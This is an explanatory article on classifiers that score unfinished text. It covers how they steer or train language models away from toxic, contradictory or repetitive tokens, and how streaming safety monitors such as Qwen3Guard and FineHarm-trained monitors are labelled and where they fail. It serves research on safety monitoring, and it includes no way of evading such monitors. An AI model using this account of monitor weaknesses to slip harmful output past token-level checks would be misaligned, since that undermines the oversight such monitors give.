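# Classifiers that score partial text and choose which tokens a language model is trained to avoid

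## What can a classifier of unfinished text add to training?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models on huge collections of human writing, and the models pick up its faults, such as insults and contradictions. They also produce faults that are rare in human writing, such as repeating one phrase over and over. One family of remedies uses a second model, a prefix classifier, which estimates how likely an unfinished text, or prefix, is to be toxic, contradictory or repetitive, either as it stands or once completed. Because the estimate comes before the text is complete, it can influence the choice of the next token. Researchers use such estimates to steer the generator (the language model) as it writes, and also to train it to give unwanted tokens a low probability without the classifier.

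### Imitation and its limits

At each step the generator gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens (real ones have tens of thousands) with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The generator either picks a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one, then adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

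Ordinary maximum-likelihood training adjusts the generator to make the training texts more probable. At every position the loss is -log p, where p is the probability the generator assigned to the actual next token. The loss is 0.40 when p is 0.67 and 2.41 when p is 0.09 (with natural logarithms, as throughout), and the correction is larger in the second case.

This loss only raises the probability of the tokens that appear in the text, whether they belong to an insult in a forum comment or a step in a recipe. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) write in *The Cringe Loss* that standard training "treats all training data as positive examples". That makes it poorly suited to web text, which is full of toxicity and bias, as Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) point out in *GeDi*.

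People have built labeled datasets of toxic comments and self-contradicting replies, and deleting the bad text before training throws that information away. These datasets provide negative examples, which are texts or tokens that the generator should learn not to produce. The standard loss has no term for negative examples, and *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) starts from this gap.

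Deleting text from the training data also doesn't fix faults that the data never contained. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue human-written openings, always choosing the most probable next token. About 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in the human text, so the articles had little repetition to delete.

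Welleck and colleagues' remedy was to add a second loss, with an adjustable weight, to the ordinary one, so that the generator learns which tokens to avoid while it continues learning what to write. For an unwanted token with probability p, this unlikelihood loss is -log(1 - p). If the generator gives the token a probability of 0.6, the loss is -log(0.4), or about 0.92. Once training has lowered the probability to 0.1, the loss is -log(0.9), or about 0.11. The slope of the loss with respect to the token's own logit is p, so the loss pushes the logit down six times as strongly at 0.6 as at 0.1.

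When the unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of an unwanted token, it raises the logits of all the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already have. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same pattern for a related penalty in reinforcement learning. So if the unwanted token is an insult and the next most likely token is another insult, the second insult gains the most. The loss contains no information about which replacement would be good. That information has to come from ordinary training text or from a source that also scores the alternatives.

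The method greatly reduced repetition. With beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in play during generation, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 0.523 to 0.013, compared with 0.006 in human text. (The paper's headline figure, a drop from 0.442 to 0.013, compares greedy generation before the method was applied with beam search after.) Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, rose only slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72.

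Repetition is easy to locate, though, because a few lines of code can find the exact repeated tokens. No such rule exists for toxicity or contradiction. People label those faults, and each label usually covers a whole reply.

### One label for twenty tokens

Suppose a moderator labels this sentence toxic: "I read your post about the bus timetable twice and I still think that you are a complete idiot." The sentence has twenty tokens if each word and the full stop count as one, and the label doesn't show which of them training should make less likely.

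If the unlikelihood loss applies to all twenty tokens, the generator learns to avoid "timetable" after "the bus". The loss is also largest for the tokens to which the generator gives the highest probability, and in a sentence like this those are mostly harmless grammatical words. If "are" has a probability of 0.9 after "that you" and "idiot" has a probability of 0.1 after "a complete", the loss is 2.30 on "are" and 0.11 on "idiot". Ordinary training text will raise the probability of "are" again, which limits the damage, but the two losses then work against each other on a harmless word.

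The proportions in the example are roughly realistic. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021) describes 8,629 English sentences in which annotators marked the toxic words. The sentences average 35 words and the marked stretches 2.29. *MUTEX* (2026) reports that most of its Urdu posts, which average only seven to nine tokens, have under 30% of their tokens marked. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), the marked stretches average 1.91 words, but in 33% of the examples with marks, the marked stretch is the entire sentence. No stretch is longer than eleven words, so these sentences must be short, and labeling the whole text does little harm in those cases.

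The most direct test of whether this difference matters in training comes from machine translation. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) used about 28,000 English-German and 31,000 Chinese-English machine translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. Error tokens made up an average of 11.0% and 13.6% of a translation, respectively. The researchers trained one model with the unlikelihood loss on the marked stretches, and another with the same loss on the whole translation whenever it contained any error. On MetricX, an automatic quality score where lower is better, the English-German results were 2.88 with marked stretches and 3.16 with whole-translation labels. Plain imitation of the same translations, errors included, also scored 3.16, so whole-translation labels gave no improvement on this score for that language pair. For Chinese-English,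 the two kinds of label gave nearly equal scores, 3.97 and 3.99.

A good part of the English-German gain came from leaving everything after the first error out of training, rather than from choosing the right tokens to make less likely. But this also requires knowing where the first error is.

The problem also occurs in newer methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model write several answers to a question and then penalises every token of the wrong ones equally. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that one such update sometimes barely raised the probability of the correct answers and sometimes lowered it, mostly on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right. Removing the penalties altogether lowered one 1.5-billion-parameter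 model's average performance by 1.3%. Weakening them only on the tokens that did the harm improved results in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Their method weakens the penalty on rejected tokens when suppressing them would also hurt the preferred reply. It improves on standard DPO by a modest 0.97 points on average across 11 benchmarks. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) instead derives token weights from a reward model, which scores replies. In one example, a reply named a search engine on too little evidence, and the method penalized the word "Google" more heavily than the words around it.

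Something has to pick out the tokens to avoid. People can do it, though they sometimes slip. One of the marks that Salemi and colleagues looked at was the fragment "r one th", cut out of a sentence about liars and thugs. Marking tokens may cost less than expected, since anyone who labels a reply as containing a false claim has to find the claim first. The bigger problem is that people can only mark text that already exists, while a generator in training keeps producing new text and could have produced many other tokens at every position.

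A prefix classifier can both locate the token that makes a sentence toxic and score alternatives to it. If it scores the example after each token, the estimated probability of toxicity might be 0.05 after "timetable", 0.2 after "a complete" and 0.95 after "idiot" (invented figures), and the jump identifies "idiot" as the token responsible. The classifier can also score other candidate tokens added to the prefix ending in "a complete", and marking the finished sentence would not provide those scores.

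A classifier's marks cost less than human marks, but they can't be assumed to be as good. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model from 2024, mark translation errors in place of people, and its agreement with human marks was 19.14 on a scale that runs to 100. Finding translation errors is probably harder than finding insults, though, and models have improved a good deal since then.

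### Steering, a scoring head and a training signal

A short formula connects a classifier's scores to the generator's probabilities. Let a stand for a wanted attribute, such as being harmless. Bayes' rule then gives

P(next token | prefix, a) ∝ P(next token | prefix) × P(a | prefix with that token added)

The first factor on the right is the generator's ordinary probability for the candidate token. The second is the classifier's probability of the attribute once that token is added to the text. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each candidate's product of the two factors by the total over all candidates makes the results sum to one.

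Suppose that after "you are a complete" a generator gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6, "stranger" 0.3 and "mystery" 0.1, and that the classifier gives the text a 0.05 probability of being harmless after "idiot" and 0.9 after either other word. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.03, 0.27 and 0.09. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.39, gives "idiot" a new probability of 0.08, "stranger" 0.69 and "mystery" 0.23. The two harmless words keep their ratio of three to one because the classifier gives them the same probability. These results are exact only if the classifier's probabilities are right. Some methods also raise the classifier's probability to a power to give it more weight, which is no longer Bayes' rule. With a power of two, "idiot" would drop below 0.005.

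Guided decoding carries out this multiplication while the generator writes. GeDi uses a small language model to score the candidates for a larger one. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a separate classifier and needs only the generator's logits. Neither method trains the generator, so "idiot" returns to 0.6 if the classifier is removed. GeDi and FUDGE still matter to training because they showed how to get usable scores for unfinished text, and later training methods use that kind of scorer. Zhang and Song (2022), in *DisCup*, describe their key idea as moving the classifier from the generation phase to the training phase. They did this because a separate classifier makes generation slower or the whole system larger, and it can make the text worse.

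Director, the system of Arora and colleagues, adds the classifier to the generator as a second output layer, or head, on the same network. Text labeled good or bad trains this head, while ordinary text trains the usual language-modeling head. The negative examples therefore affect training by changing the weights that the two heads share. However, the language-modeling head still has only the imitation loss, and Director still multiplies the two heads' outputs at every token it writes. Setting the classifier's weight in this product to zero leaves a standard language model.

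The classifier can also be used to train the generator, changing the generator's own probabilities so that the classifier isn't needed afterwards. In DisCup, the classifier scores the generator's most probable candidate tokens. A likelihood term then raises the probabilities of tokens with good scores, and an unlikelihood term lowers the probabilities of those with bad scores. DisCup trains only an artificial prompt of about ten tokens placed in front of the model, so the probabilities change but the model's weights do not. In CRINGE, the method of Adolphs and colleagues, a classifier labels whole replies that the generator has written, and the loss contrasts each token of a bad reply with an alternative from the generator's top predictions. Every token of a bad reply therefore counts as a negative example, so the generator is again trained to avoid the bus timetable. Both losses are meant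 to move the probability of "idiot" toward the 0.08 that Bayes' rule gives, though neither targets that value exactly. If the classifier wrongly flagged "stranger", training would lower that word's probability too, and there would be no separate classifier to switch off later.

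## How is a classifier taught to judge text that is not finished?

People usually label whole texts, so the datasets that could train a prefix classifier contain very few judgments about partial text. One option is to train an ordinary classifier on complete texts and use it on incomplete ones. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to separate harmful replies by language models from harmless ones. On complete replies, the model reached a macro F1 of 92.75, where 100 would mean no errors. (F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are harmful with the share of harmful replies that are flagged. Macro F1 averages this figure with the matching one for harmless replies.) When the same model read each reply as it grew and could flag it partway through, the score fell to 78.60. It caught 98% of the harmful replies,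 up from 92%, but let through only 63% of the harmless ones, down from 93%.

Some of this fall comes from the number of checks, since a classifier that runs after every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. But a monitor that the same researchers trained on labels for individual tokens had just as many chances and scored 97.45, so the training must matter a great deal. *ADTGuard* (2026) points out that developers still often train such monitors only on labels for whole replies.

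There are several ways to label unfinished text. They differ in the resources they require and in whether the labels describe the text so far or what it will probably become.

### Giving every prefix the final label

The method that takes the least work is to copy the label of a finished text onto every one of its prefixes, as Yang and Klein do in FUDGE. If each word counts as a token, the toxic comment "You are a complete idiot" yields five training examples, all labeled "toxic": "You", "You are", "You are a", "You are a complete" and the full comment.

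This looks absurd, because there is nothing toxic about "You are". It works because other comments begin the same way. Suppose a collection contains 100 comments that start with "You are a complete", and 20 of them are toxic (invented figures). The classifier then sees the same prefix 100 times, with the label "toxic" 20 times and "harmless" 80 times, and it has to give the same score s every time. The -log p loss, with p now the probability it gave to the label, averages out to

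-0.2 log(s) - 0.8 log(1 - s)

The average loss is lowest at s = 0.2, where it is 0.50. It would be 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 0.64 at a score of 0.05. So although each inherited label is crude, the score that fits them best is the share of such beginnings that end up toxic. A classifier trained this way learns to predict how the text will turn out, so it can give "You are a complete" a score well above zero even if nothing is wrong with those four words.

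In real collections of text, most prefixes longer than a few words occur only once, so the classifier has to generalize from similar ones, which doesn't guarantee accurate scores. The method's main advantage is that it requires almost no work beyond the original labeling. Nobody has to write or judge any new text, and a labeled comment of twenty tokens provides twenty examples.

Yang and Klein tested the method on poetry, among other tasks. They gave their generator, GPT-2 Medium, the first line of a closing couplet from one of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second. The new line had to have ten syllables in iambic meter, rhyme with the first line, and end a sentence. A rule-based program checked these requirements. For training data, the researchers sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium. They cut out stretches of roughly 10 to 30 syllables, removed up to ten syllables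 from the end of each, and trained three small networks on what remained. One network predicted whether the complete stretch would be in meter, another whether it would end on a given rhyme sound, and the third whether it would end a sentence. No one had to label the data by hand, because a program could determine the labels from the part the researchers had removed.

FUDGE produced a correct line 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a copy of GPT-2 Medium that the researchers had fine-tuned on similar data and 0% for the unmodified model. The 10 million training texts contained essentially no correct couplets, so the networks had learned the three properties separately and FUDGE combined them during generation. Shakespeare's own lines scored 45%, mostly because the checking program rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations, and Yang and Klein warn against reading much into how close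 this is to FUDGE's score. The constraint also lowered an automatic grammar score from 0.52 for the unmodified model to 0.44, the same as for the fine-tuned copy.

One of the successful lines shows how predicting the ending helps. The line had to rhyme with "fear", and after seven syllables FUDGE could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. A classifier that only checked the text so far for a rhyme would have had no reason to favor "pretty", which doesn't rhyme with "fear".

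To save computation, FUDGE scores only the generator's 200 most probable tokens at each step. Yang and Klein varied this number in a second experiment, in which the generator had to write about a given topic. The main score counts how many different topic words from a held-out list appear in a text. It was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so doubling the number of candidates from 200 to 400 improved it only slightly. However, FUDGE can't find a good token that the generator ranks below 200th, which is one reason it can't guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute.

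### Counting how continuations end

When a prefix inherits its label from the full text, the label reflects only one ending. If the generator wrote the text, that ending is one random sample of the endings it could have produced, so the label is 0 or 1 even where the true chance of a bad ending is 0.6. To get a better estimate, the developers have the generator finish the prefix several times and use an ordinary full-text classifier to judge each result. These sampled continuations are called rollouts, and the share that end badly becomes the prefix's label.

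If 12 of 20 rollouts from "You are a complete" end in an insult, the label is 0.6. The standard error of this label is the square root of p(1 - p)/k, where p is the true chance of an insult and k is the number of rollouts, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. For p = 0.6, the standard error is 0.11 with 20 rollouts and 0.05 with 100.

The computation required grows quickly with the length of the text. Labeling a single 400-word training reply with ten rollouts after every word, each continuing to the original length, takes 4,000 rollouts and about 800,000 generated words. The full-text classifier then has to read all 4,000 completed replies.

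Rollouts, like inherited labels, train a classifier to predict how unfinished text will turn out, but with rollouts it is clear that the prediction applies to the generator that produced them. In the collection of comments above, one in five writers followed "You are a complete" with something toxic. A generator that gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 at that point will produce toxic continuations far more often, so the label from its rollouts will be right for that generator but wrong for the commenters.

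### Fitting each score to the one that follows

One can also average over the possible continuations without sampling any of them. The chance that a text will end badly is the average of the same chance one token later, weighted by how likely the generator is to choose each token:

V(prefix) = sum over all tokens z of P(z | prefix) × V(prefix with z added)

Here V is the expected outcome and P is the generator's probability. In the earlier example, the generator gave "idiot" a probability of 0.6, "stranger" 0.3 and "mystery" 0.1. If the classifier's toxicity scores for the three longer texts are 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1, "You are a complete" should have a score of 0.57 + 0.03 + 0.01, or 0.61.

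Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a prefix scorer on this equation. At the end of a text, the scorer's target is the verdict from a reward model or a rule. Everywhere else, the target is the weighted average of the scorer's current scores one token later. Each update holds the target fixed and moves only the earlier score toward it. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. At first the scorer has reliable information only about the ends of texts, but over many updates that information spreads back toward the beginnings. Errors can spread back in the same way. If the scorer wrongly gives "You are a complete stranger" a high toxicity score, the score for "You are a complete" also rises.

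The equation weights the next tokens by the generator's probabilities, so the method needs no rollouts and the training texts don't have to come from the generator. But the developers need access to those probabilities throughout training, as well as a score for every candidate token at every position.

Mudgal and colleagues compared temporal-difference training with training on inherited labels. They proved that, under certain conditions, a scorer trained on inherited labels moves toward the same solution as one trained on the true expected outcomes, provided that the generator itself wrote the texts. The two methods therefore have the same target scores, but inherited labels should be noisier because each reflects only one ending, while the temporal-difference target averages over many next tokens.

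The experiments only partly support this. Using a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the researchers tested both scorers on pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had picked the more helpful or harmless one. The scorer trained on inherited labels matched people's choices on 62.9% of the test pairs and the temporal-difference scorer on 63.1%, which is no real difference. Guessing would give 50%. Both did clearly worse than the reward model that had supplied their training signal, which scored 70.9%.

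The two scorers differed more when Mudgal and colleagues replaced human preference with reply length, which a program can measure exactly. The scorer trained on inherited labels made much noisier predictions than the temporal-difference scorer. The researchers also used each scorer to choose among short blocks of text during generation. Choosing from 6 blocks at a time, the temporal-difference scorer did about as well as sampling 50 complete replies and keeping the longest. The other scorer did much worse, and the researchers suspect its noisier predictions were the reason. This test is better evidence about unfinished text than the accuracy and noise measurements, which used finished replies, but it covers only a very simple attribute.

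The temporal-difference scorer also depended less on its generator than the equation suggests. Mudgal and colleagues paired it with two other PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it still performed about as well as picking the best of many complete replies.

### Labels for the text as it stands

Inherited labels, rollouts and temporal-difference targets all train a classifier to predict how the finished text will be judged. To learn whether a partial text is already unwanted, a classifier needs labels based only on the text so far.

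For some attributes, a simple rule is enough to judge unfinished text. Yang and Klein call an attribute "prefix-checkable" if a program can guarantee it by never choosing a word that immediately breaks the constraint. Meter and rhyme qualify, and an earlier poetry system called Hafez enforces them this way, so it could have had a perfect success rate on the couplets. A ban on a list of slurs would also qualify. Topic and formality don't, and neither does toxicity in general, because a writer can build an insult from acceptable words. FUDGE doesn't require an attribute to be prefix-checkable, so the same method works for both rhyme and formality.

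Where no rule exists, somebody or something has to read the prefix. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a procedure that combines such a reading with rollouts. Qwen3Guard is a family of safety classifiers, and one version gives a verdict after every token of a reply. To train it, the team started with replies that already had the label "unsafe" or "controversial" and looked for the token at which the trouble begins:

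1. Several different language models continue the reply from every prefix, and Qwen3Guard's full-text version judges the results. A prefix becomes a suspect if at least 85% of its rollouts are unsafe or controversial. The team settled on 85% because it matched human judgments well in pilot experiments.
2. A large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads each suspect prefix on its own, with instructions to judge only the words in front of it and not to guess at the rest.
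3. The first token at which both tests find the text unsafe becomes the boundary. That token and all later ones receive the label of the whole reply, and the earlier ones count as safe.

The team added the second step because rollouts overstate the risk of some tokens. Language models sometimes go on to write harmful things whatever the last token was. If a user has asked how to break into an email account and the reply so far is "Sure, here are the steps", most rollouts may well be harmful even though those words are not. The judge does not flag such a prefix, so the boundary marks harm that is already present. Rollouts are still a useful check on the judge. They would probably also keep a reply from being flagged if it opens with a racist claim in order to refute it, since most of the finished versions would pass.

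Tokens after the boundary also inherit their labels. A closing sentence that recommends seeing a lawyer counts as unsafe because harmful instructions came before it. This works for a monitor, which should already have stopped the reply by that point. It works much less well for training, because the boundary token is the only one whose label depends on which token was chosen.

In tests, the team found that people often disagreed about which token was the first unsafe one, so it asked annotators to mark sentences instead. The classifier's first alarm fell in the marked sentence in nearly 86% of 813 replies. The team had dropped the replies on which annotators disagreed, so the figure leaves out the hardest cases. When the classifier judged token by token, its F1 was on average only about two points lower than the full-text version's.

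Li and colleagues tried three ways of labeling harmful tokens without the computation that rollouts require. First, they compared versions of one language model with and without safety training, and marked tokens to which the two gave very different probabilities. Second, they asked GPT-4o-mini to make harmful replies harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words. Third, they had a language model label each sentence as harmful or not, and marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences. Monitors trained on the three sets of labels reached macro F1 scores of 89.92, 92.76 and 97.91, respectively. The researchers used the third method to build FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and replies.

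Those scores measure how well the monitors sorted whole replies, not whether the rule marked the right words, and there is good reason to doubt that it did. In the earlier comment about the bus timetable, the rule marks "post", "bus" and "timetable" along with "idiot", because they are all nouns in a toxic sentence. It marks 32.8% of the words in harmful replies to harmful prompts, which make up nearly all the harmful replies. Li and colleagues inspected the labels by hand and found those from the other two methods unreasonable, but they concede that their own rule misses some nuances of harm. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) finds that such labels don't reliably show where the harm begins.

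Li and colleagues' labels describe words already on the page, but their monitor learns a little about the future too. During training, a second scorer reads the complete reply and estimates the probability h that it is harmful. An additional loss then compares h with t, the highest score of any single token:

-log(1 - h + h × t)

When h is 0.9, the loss is 1.27 if t is 0.2 and 0.05 if t is 0.95. A harmful verdict on the whole reply thus requires at least one token with a high score. Removing this loss cut the macro F1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor from 97.91 to 92.53, but the 7-billion-parameter monitor lost only 1.3 points.

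The full monitor stops harmful replies after an average of 18% of their tokens, probably in large part because of where the harm occurs rather than because the monitor predicts it. Almost half of the sentences in FineHarm's harmful replies are harmful, and the *SingProbe Technical Report* observes that most unsafe replies in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start.

Some newer work labels the growing text at the end of each sentence instead of after each token. SingProbe does this to find where a reply becomes unsafe. *SentGuard* (2026) does it too, arguing that token-by-token checks often judge a prefix that is too incomplete. Sentence labels are easier to defend and a sensible choice for a monitor, but they don't help a training method decide between "timetable" and "idiot" when both words are in the same sentence, because both get the same label.

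### Already unwanted, or likely to become so

The two meanings usually coincide once an insult has appeared. A comment that contains "you are a complete idiot" is toxic now and will most likely be toxic when it ends. The meanings differ before the insult appears, and they can differ afterwards if the writer turns out to be quoting someone. For a rhyme at the end of a line, only the prediction about the finished line is useful until the line is nearly over.

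Yang and Klein's topic experiment offers some evidence that looking ahead helps. A simple baseline added a fixed bonus to the logit of every word on a topic list, so it considered only the next token. It often got stuck repeating the listed words and scored 0.14, below the unmodified generator's 0.22. FUDGE, whose classifier predicted whether the listed words would appear later, scored 0.59. On the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship" although "ship" was not on the list, and the ship led to "Earth", which was. But the baseline had no trained classifier, so looking ahead may not explain the whole gap.

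The meaning of the classifier's labels determines which tokens the generator is trained to avoid. Suppose a classifier that predicts how the text will end scores "You are a" at 0.3, "You are a complete" at 0.61 and "You are a complete idiot" at 0.95. The score rises by 0.31 at "complete" and by 0.34 at "idiot", so a method that penalizes tokens in proportion to the rise would penalize both about equally. If the classifier instead judged only the text so far, its score would stay near zero until "idiot", and the method would penalize only that token. Penalizing "complete" would prevent some insults, but it would also make the generator less likely to write "You are a complete stranger".

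The prediction also becomes outdated as training succeeds. If training lowers the probability of "idiot" from 0.6 to 0.08 and that probability moves to the other two words, the correct score for "You are a complete" falls from 0.61 to 0.17. Without retraining, the classifier will still score it 0.61 and keep penalizing "complete" for insults that the generator has mostly stopped writing.

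## What does a score on unfinished text mean, and when is it calibrated?

A score of 0.61 for "You are a complete" is a forecast, so no single ending can prove it right or wrong. A prefix classifier is calibrated if, across many prefixes, about 30% of those it scores at 0.3 turn out toxic, about 90% of those it scores at 0.9 do, and so on. Readers can already judge a finished comment, but whether a prefix turns out toxic depends on words that don't exist yet, so the frequency depends on who writes them. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a partial solution's chance of success relative to a particular language model, as the probability that this model reaches a correct answer if it continues from there.

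A classifier that judges only the text so far needs to be checked differently, by comparing its scores with readers' judgments of the same partial text. This check doesn't depend on who would have continued the text.

### The same prefix under two generators

Suppose one generator, trained on customer-service transcripts, continues "You are a complete" with something toxic 5% of the time, and another, trained on forum arguments, does so 40% of the time (invented figures). The correct score for this text is 0.05 for the first generator and 0.40 for the second. A classifier trained on an even mixture of their texts would give it a score of about 0.23, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. More data from the same mixture would only bring the score closer to 0.23.

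Which of two prefixes is riskier can depend on the generator. Suppose "You are such a" ends badly 10% of the time under two generators, while another prefix ends badly less often than that under the first generator and much more often under the second. The two prefixes then rank in opposite orders under the two generators. A fixed correction that maps each old score to a new one can't fix this, because it would have to reverse the order.

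Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score into two parts. If generator A produced the training labels and generator B will finish the text, then

score - chance under B = (score - chance under A) + (chance under A - chance under B)

Suppose a classifier trained on the customer-service generator's texts scores the prefix at 0.08. The correct score is 0.05 for that generator and 0.40 for the forum generator, so the classifier's error for the forum generator is 0.08 - 0.40, or -0.32. The classifier's inaccuracy on the customer-service generator contributes 0.03 to this error, and the change of generator contributes -0.35. Better training on the customer-service generator's texts can remove only the 0.03.

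Qiao and colleagues tested a scorer that estimates the chance that a partial solution to a math problem with images will lead to a correct final answer. They built it on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its errors were spread around zero on new problems from a collection used in training, but were much larger on a geometry collection they had left out. When a weaker model, with 2 billion parameters, finished each partial solution 16 times, the scores were too high on average, even for familiar kinds of problem. A success rate estimated from 16 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.125 for any one prefix, but that noise wouldn't bias the average. A toxicity classifier would instead score too low if its labels came from a well-behaved generator and it was then used on a worse one.

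Park and colleagues found similar optimism in two existing scorers for math solutions, Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM, especially for weaker models and harder problems. They don't find this surprising, since the scorers have no information about which model will finish the solution.

Training also changes the generator, sometimes greatly. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists a toxicity probability of 0.254 for GPT-2 Large on a standard set of prompts, compared with 0.044 after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and 0.026 after DPO. Most rows in its table come from other papers and may not be strictly comparable. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022) explains that the usual measure counts a prompt if at least one of 25 sampled continuations is toxic, rather than averaging over continuations, so a prompt with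 a 1% chance per continuation would count 22% of the time. Still, a classifier calibrated for the original GPT-2 Large would almost certainly overestimate the risk in the trained versions.

Choosing among candidates depends only on the order of their scores, as Park and colleagues point out, so a scorer that reports half the true risk everywhere still picks the safest one. This may explain why the scorer built by Mudgal and colleagues, which they used to make such choices, kept working when they paired it with other generators. Calibration matters when a system uses the size of the score, as when it stops a reply at a risk of 0.5 or multiplies probabilities by Bayes' rule.

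### A score must equal the average of the next scores

Temporal-difference training produces its targets from an equation that sets each score to the weighted average of the scores one token later. Any calibrated forecast has to satisfy the same equation, however a developer obtained the scores.

Suppose a generator has two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the texts that result have scores of 0.1 and 0.8. The score before the choice must be

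0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31

If the classifier gives the prefix 0.5 instead, at least one of the three scores is wrong, and a developer can discover this without finishing any text. If a different generator had the probabilities the other way round, the prefix's score would have to be 0.59 to be consistent with the same two scores. Scores that are consistent for one generator are therefore usually inconsistent for another.

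A related check is whether the score stays the same on average from one token to the next in fresh samples from the generator. In the example, the score falls by 0.21 with probability 0.7 and rises by 0.49 with probability 0.3, so the average change is zero. If the scores tend to climb, the early scores are too low.

Passing these checks isn't enough, because a classifier that scores every prefix at 0.5 passes them all. The condition only constrains how neighboring scores relate to each other, so the scores on finished texts must also be right. If they are, and the condition holds at every step, then all the earlier scores are right too.

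Scores for the text as it stands need not satisfy the condition. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives a toy example in which someone asks whether to text a person who is bad for them. "Don't" and "block" are each healthy advice, "don't block" is the opposite, and "don't block your healing" is healthy again. A score for the words so far flips as single tokens are added, while a forecast for each prefix averages the scores of the complete answers that can still follow, weighted by their probability.

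Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, made the condition part of a scorer's training. Their system, NADO, steers a fixed generator, as FUDGE does. It needs a rule or classifier that gives each finished text a yes or no, for example on whether a sentence contains certain keywords. The generator itself writes the training texts, and each prefix inherits the verdict on its text. A second loss term then compares the score q of a prefix with p, the weighted average of the scores one token later:

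p log(p/q) + (1 - p) log((1 - p)/(1 - q))

This is zero when p and q are equal, and 0.07 when p is 0.31 and q is 0.5. Training reduces it by bringing p and q closer together.

NADO multiplies the generator's probability for each token by the chance of a good ending after the token, divided by the chance before it. In the example, the chance is 0.69 before the next token, and 0.9 or 0.2 after it, depending on the token. The new probabilities are 0.7 × 0.9/0.69, or about 0.91, and 0.3 × 0.2/0.69, or about 0.09, which add up to one. If the prefix were scored 0.6, which is inconsistent with the scores after the two tokens, the new probabilities would add up to 1.15 and the system would have to rescale them.

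Meng and colleagues also prove limits on how far the steered texts can stray from the ideal, the generator's own output with the unwanted texts removed. If every score is within a factor δ of the truth, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) stays below (2L + 2) log δ for a text of L tokens. If the scores also satisfy the condition, it stays below 2 log δ at any length. For scores within 10% of the truth and a text of 20 tokens, the limits are 4.0 and 0.19. These are worst cases, though, and staying within 10% everywhere is hard for a classifier where the true chance is one in a thousand.

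In practice, the extra loss term mostly helped by making the quality of the text much more stable. Meng and colleagues trained NADO to make a generator include given words in a sentence. Without the term, long training made the sentences worse but did not reduce the share of given words they included.

Meng and colleagues also compared NADO with FUDGE at making translations of casual Spanish conversations more formal. NADO scored 20.84 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and FUDGE scored 17.96. NADO's formality score was also slightly higher, at 0.54 to 0.51. The researchers suspect that FUDGE did worse because its classifier was trained on a separate formality dataset rather than the translation model's own output. That fits the argument about generators, but the two systems also differ in loss and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

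*DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original NADO relies heavily on the extra term to meet the condition, and that the training signal weakens when the wanted attribute is rare. The weak signal is probably less of a problem for harmlessness, which most generators' texts already have, than for including a list of keywords.

### A scorer that has learned only from finished text

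Developers usually train reward models on pairs of complete replies, of which people preferred one. The standard loss for a pair is

-log σ(r(preferred) - r(rejected))

where r is the score of a reply and σ, the logistic function, turns the difference into a probability. Nothing in this loss involves a partial reply. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, state the consequence as a theorem: a reward model that minimizes the loss may give partial replies any scores whatever. Their proof treats the score of a text as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training determines the total for a complete reply, and infinitely many sets of contributions add up to the same total.

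Their counterexample is a scorer in which every token contributes zero except the last, which contributes the whole score. It ranks complete replies as well as any other scorer. But on "You are a complete idiot." the score would stay at zero through "idiot" and change only at the full stop. In guided decoding, this scorer would not change the generator's probabilities until the final token, after the insult has been generated.

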